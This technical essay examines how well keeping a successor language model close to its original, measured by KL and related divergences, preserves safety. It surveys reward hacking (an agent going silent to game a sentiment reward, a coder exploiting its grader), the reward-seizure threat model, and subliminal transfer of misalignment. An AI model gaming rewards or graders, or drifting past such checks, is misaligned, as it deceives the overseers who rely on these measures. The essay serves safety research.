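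Searches turned up no study of how refusals carry over to tool calls. The nearest evidence is from *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), which studies outputs that software or a robot can act on directly. Shayegani and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about images. The requests in each pair differ only in whether they ask the model to answer in ordinary text or to mark a point or draw a box. Averaged over five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for points and boxes than for text, depending on the type of harm. Safety instructions in the system prompt didn't close the gap. The paper therefore proposes fine-tuning on refusals in the new format, together with ordinary marking tasks and harmless requests so that the model doesn't refuse too much.

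An original model used as an anchor may have the same weakness. If it refuses a harmful request in prose but complies when the answer is a tool call, a successor that matches it exactly will do the same. In that case, asking the original about the action in plain words is safer than having it score the tool call, because the original learned to refuse in prose.

The original cannot score robot movements, because they are streams of numbers rather than text. *HazardArena* (2026) tested two fixes on models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data cut the share of dangerous tasks completed from 22 to 1 percent in one model and from 33 to 4 percent in another. Success on safe tasks stayed about the same, at a modest 25 and 36 percent. The other fix left the robot's model unchanged and used a separate vision-language model to either approve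 each action or make the robot hold still. A judge that read only the instruction stopped more dangerous tasks than one that also saw the scene, but it stopped more safe ones too. A text-only original could take this role, but it would have to judge each action from a description and would supply only a veto instead of a divergence.

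## What closeness to the original still guarantees

Even if a developer knew the exact divergence between a successor's finished texts and the original's, limiting it would still allow serious changes, especially in responses that the original almost never gave.

### How likely a rare response can become

Take any kind of response, such as one that gives away a user's password. Let q be its probability under the original and p its probability under the successor. Sorting all responses into this kind and everything else can't increase the divergence, so

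KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The two sides are equal if the successor keeps the original's proportions within each group, so the formula also gives the smallest KL divergence needed to raise the response to a given probability. Raising a response from one in a billion to 50 percent requires 0.5 · ln(0.5/10⁻⁹) + 0.5 · ln 0.5, or about 9.7 nats. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, that is roughly 0.01 nats per token.

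The table shows the highest probability that a response can reach under three limits on the total divergence.

| Probability under the original | Limit of 0.1 nats | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

A low probability q under the original gives little protection, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of q. With a limit of 1 nat, a response that is a million times rarer than another under the original can still become about a quarter as likely as the other under the successor. Even 0.7 percent is a lot for a widely used model, because a successor that handles 1,000 such requests is almost certain to give the response at least once.

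If the limit of 0.1 nats applies only to an average over prompts, it even allows 9.7 nats on one prompt in a hundred.

### Why an imitator allows more than people would

How much protection closeness to the original model gives depends on how unlikely bad behaviour is under that model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained to imitate people gives some bad strategies a much higher probability than those people would.

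Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training on human text makes the divergence from people to the model small, so the model gives a reasonable probability to what people do, but it may still give some probability to what people never do. If people never take a certain action and the model takes it 1 percent of the time, the divergence from people to the model is only 0.01 nats. A successor identical to the model then has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people.

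The main argument has four premises:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.
2. Training on a reward can amplify those actions, because the penalty depends on the imitator's probabilities and not on what people would do.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions. A program that searches for the best-rewarded action can be short even if the action is complicated.
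4. A careful imitator prefers simple explanations, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

A model can therefore earn nearly the maximum reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues consider this dangerous because the reward is only a proxy, and a sufficiently capable agent might maximize it by taking control of how people assign it.

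The proof uses an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximizing reward. If the switch adds 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and data from before the event can't change that ratio. A successor that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, however long it then follows the new strategy. More training data helps very little, because the supply of simple events that have never happened before shrinks extremely slowly.

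Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a real model by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model Mixtral-8x7B was both the student and the reference. The reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent could diverge from the reference by a total of 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the allowed divergence, but the reference then predicted more silence, so continuing added little. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. A language model that compared transcripts rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time.

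With a divergence budget of 10 nats, an agent can make an outcome certain only if the reference model gives it a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so their agent, which did this, was probably further from people than from the model that imitates them. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget reduced the divergence per token but didn't make silence less frequent, which is a good reason to report the total divergence.

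The experiment supports the claim that a reward can steer a model into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the most rewarding strategies are generally simple. Real models also only loosely resemble the idealized imitator. An original model that has also learned to refuse harmful requests may give some bad actions a much lower probability than a pure imitator would. But its safety training covered a limited range of situations, so the premise about unfamiliar ones still applies.

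### When the grader makes very large errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a different weakness. They write the reward U as the sum of true quality V and an error X, and ask whether a small divergence keeps the errors from taking over. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function:

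eˢˣ · Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0

If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. The construction takes responses with a reward above some large number t and raises their total probability to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average reward. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

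| Reward above | New probability | Cost with the heavy tail | Cost with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero as t grows. The average reward rises, but nearly all the responses are the same as before, so their true quality hardly changes. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, reducing the penalty makes the true quality of the optimal model rise without limit.

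In tests of two open reward models, the rewards mostly appeared light-tailed. The highest-scoring text found by a search for one of them was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

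The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will produce them. This failure can't happen when the reward has a fixed maximum, as it does when answers are only marked right or wrong. Even with a maximum, a harmful response can still become common, because it only needs a slightly higher reward than the alternatives.

### The case for the penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a positive reason for using the penalty. They treat the original model as a prior, the probabilities held before seeing new evidence, and the reward as that evidence. The optimum of the penalized objective is then the updated distribution.

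That optimum only reweights the original by exp(r(x, y) / β), so a fixed penalty coefficient β gives a guarantee that a limit on total divergence does not. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the original. With β = 0.1, a one-in-a-billion response reaches at most 0.002 percent, compared with 52 percent under a limit of 10 nats. The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls. With β = 0.05, the same response can reach 33 percent if it receives the full reward and all others receive none. At β = 0.0025, which a freshly pretrained successor might need, the factor is e⁴⁰⁰, too large for the guarantee to be useful. The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the optimum.

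The update is only as good as the reward it uses as evidence. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part and shows that the optimum uses both as evidence. In one of its examples, this lowers the share of acceptable responses, even though the reward had looked predictive beforehand.

Experiments support using a KL penalty when the reward model is flawed. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. With a reward model retrained to score unfamiliar responses cautiously, models did better without the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often achieves little more than stopping training at the same divergence, since it raises the measured reward but not the true one.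 Both results suggest that staying close to the original helps mainly because the reward model is more reliable on familiar text, which is a different benefit from preserving the original's values.

### Chains of references

These guarantees apply to models kept close to a fixed original. If a developer keeps each generation close only to the one before it, divergence from the original can grow much faster than the sum of the divergences between successive generations.

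Suppose a single score describes how cautious each response is, and a model's scores follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. Shifting the curve by m produces a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so a shift of 0.2 produces 0.02 nats. Five such shifts in the same direction move the curve by 1.0, which puts it 0.5 nats from the original, five times the sum of the individual divergences. The total can exceed the sum because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third.

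Total variation does obey it. This measure is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event.

| Generations | Sum of the KL steps | KL from the original | Sum of the total variation steps | Total variation from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0.95 |

No generation moved more than 0.02 nats from its predecessor. But after 20 generations, 16 percent of responses reach a score that only three in ten million of the original model's responses reached.

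A developer can add up total variation across generations, but total variation is a poor penalty. It penalizes a rise in an action's probability from one in a billion to 1 percent about as much as a rise from 50 to 51 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

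The Bayesian reading shows another way in which chains go wrong. Suppose each generation reaches the optimum for the same reward, with the previous generation as its reference. After n generations, the result is

πₙ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(n · r(x, y) / β)

If each generation uses the previous one as its reference, n generations produce the same result as a single generation with β divided by n, because each round applies the same reward again. Suppose a grader mistakenly gives a reward of 1 to a one-in-a-billion response and 0 to everything else, and β is 0.1. The response's probability rises to 0.002 percent in the first generation, 33 percent in the second and more than 99.9 percent in the third. With the original as the reference every time, it would stay at 0.002 percent. This is a strong argument for keeping one fixed reference, although the example assumes that the grader never corrects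 its mistake.

A redesign complicates even a fixed reference, because the translated or converted copy, π̃₀, differs from the original. The divergence then splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ π̃₀) + E log [π̃₀(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The average is taken over the successor's responses, so an error in the copy that looked negligible on the original's own text can matter here. If the copy gives a harmful response 1 percent of the time and the original gives it once in a billion times, the successor can adopt the copy's rate without any penalty. Such errors would accumulate if a developer made each copy from the previous one. Converting the unmodified original for each redesign limits the error to that of a single conversion.

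### Hidden traits in unrelated text

A penalty compares outputs on particular prompts, so it may not carry over a disposition that those prompts don't reveal. But research on subliminal learning shows that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After training on the numbers, a student that started from the same model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. In another test, learning to write insecure code had made the teacher broadly misaligned. A student trained on that teacher's filtered number lists gave misaligned answers to about 10 percent of neutral questions, roughly ten times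 the rate of the controls.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights. A theorem helps explain why shared starting weights matter. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher takes a small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, its weights never move against the teacher's change and almost always move partly in the same direction. With different starting weights, the same change to the outputs may need an unrelated change to the weights.

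Later replications found that the barrier was not absolute. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the starting weights, training data and architecture of small models. The table shows how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Share above all controls | Median gain (percentage points) |
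|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues also used on-policy distillation with the reverse KL, which is the anchored objective without a reward. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some from different families. The students trained on their own text, with mentions of bears removed, but the training still used the teacher's probabilities for the word. In a related test with forward KL, removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer, and almost none remained when the teacher was smaller than the student. An anchor that compares whole probability distributions can therefore pass on preferences that never appear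 in the text. Between different models, much of this transfer seems to depend on the probabilities of obviously related words.

These results suggest that a successor with fresh weights is less likely to pick up a hidden fault from text that a corrupted model wrote. For the same reason, it may fail to pick up good dispositions that the anchor's prompts never elicit. They also suggest that a converted copy, which starts with most of the original's weights, is more likely to inherit hidden traits, good and bad. A change of modality may not block them. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained models on number lists and used them to interpret prompts for an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often.

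Keeping a model close to its original doesn't necessarily protect it from hidden traits in new training data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that several ways of limiting change to a model made it pick up more of a hidden preference. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student whose weights could all change freely named the cat 3 percent of the time. A student restricted to a very small set of changes did so 87 percent of the time. In a preference-training experiment with data from pairs scored by a biased teacher, a stronger KL pull towards the reference also increased the transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple changes, and that learning a general liking for cats is simpler than memorizing thousands of lists.

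Most of these experiments study simple traits, such as a preference for an animal, so they provide little evidence about honesty or care. Many important values also show up in responses to relevant prompts, where a developer can compare them directly. The hidden route matters most for dispositions that no one thinks to test.

### One number for knowledge, style and values

Even on well-chosen prompts, a single divergence doesn't show what has changed. Suppose a successor has information about recent events, which adds 15 nats to a typical 200-token response, and writes in a plainer style, which adds 0.15 nats per token, or 30 nats. It also complies with a certain harmful request 20 percent of the time, up from 1 percent for the original. The change in compliance adds 0.2 · ln 20 + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.99), or 0.43 nats, which is less than 1 percent of the total, so a slightly closer match in style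 would more than offset it.

A stronger KL penalty limits both wanted and unwanted changes. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on programming problems with a grader it could trick. In one test, the model exploited the grader 49.8 percent of the time. Increasing the penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three points of its level before this training, so most of the benefit of training was lost.

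The chain rule offers a partial way to separate the changes. If a classifier assigns each response to a category g, such as refusing, complying or asking a question, then

KL(responses) = KL(categories) + E[KL(responses within category g)]

The developer can set a strict limit on the divergence between categories and a looser one on the wording within them. If the categories don't separate honest refusals from dishonest ones, a successor that still refuses but starts giving dishonest reasons is subject only to the looser limit, because the change counts as wording.

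### Narrower prompts and stricter limits

Measuring only on prompts that call for a value judgement has a similar advantage. Most new knowledge is irrelevant to whether a model should help someone stalk a former partner, so a departure from the original on such a prompt is easier to interpret. But someone has to choose the prompts, and the result doesn't cover situations they leave out. Sampling also rarely produces a one-in-a-billion response. Both models can score a forbidden response without generating it, but each score covers only one wording.

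A limit on the worst case addresses the rare-event problem. The strictest version caps the largest log-ratio of any response. Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give large ratios more weight than KL does, offers a compromise. Its order-2 version is

D₂(π ‖ π₀) = ln Σ π(y)² / π₀(y)

For a response with a probability of one in a billion under the original, the limits allow the following maximum probabilities:

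| Limit on | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 in 17 | 1 in 2 |
| Order-2 Rényi divergence | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 210 |
| Largest log-ratio | 1 in 370 million | 1 in 45,000 |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) responds to *Catastrophic Goodhart* using Rényi divergence. It proves that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the reward bounded for some kinds of heavy tail. This theoretical result is about rewards and doesn't show that the resulting model keeps the original's values.

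The largest log-ratio also adds up along a chain of generations, as total variation does, but no sample of responses can prove that a model stays under a cap D on that ratio. A program can enforce the cap on each response. The successor generates a draft, both models score it, and if the log-ratio exceeds D, the program discards the draft and has the successor generate another. If a share A of the drafts passes, no response can be more than e^D / A times as likely as it was under the original. With D = 5 and half of the drafts passing, a response that had a one-in-a-billion chance under the original has at most about a three-in-ten-million chance.

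Cohen and colleagues instead propose changing the reference to a cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about human behavior assigns to it. If one of those hypotheses is true, a model's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from people, so a limit on the first also limits the second. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

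All these stricter limits also restrict new knowledge. If the original gives the correct name of a new medicine one time in a million, a cap of 10 nats lets the successor give it at most about 2 percent of the time. A successor pretrained from scratch may also differ so much in style that almost every draft fails the check. A developer can apply the strict cap only to prompts about conduct and a looser limit elsewhere, but some requests belong in both groups. For example, answering a question about a safe dose of the new medicine requires both knowledge the original never had and the caution the anchor is supposed to preserve.
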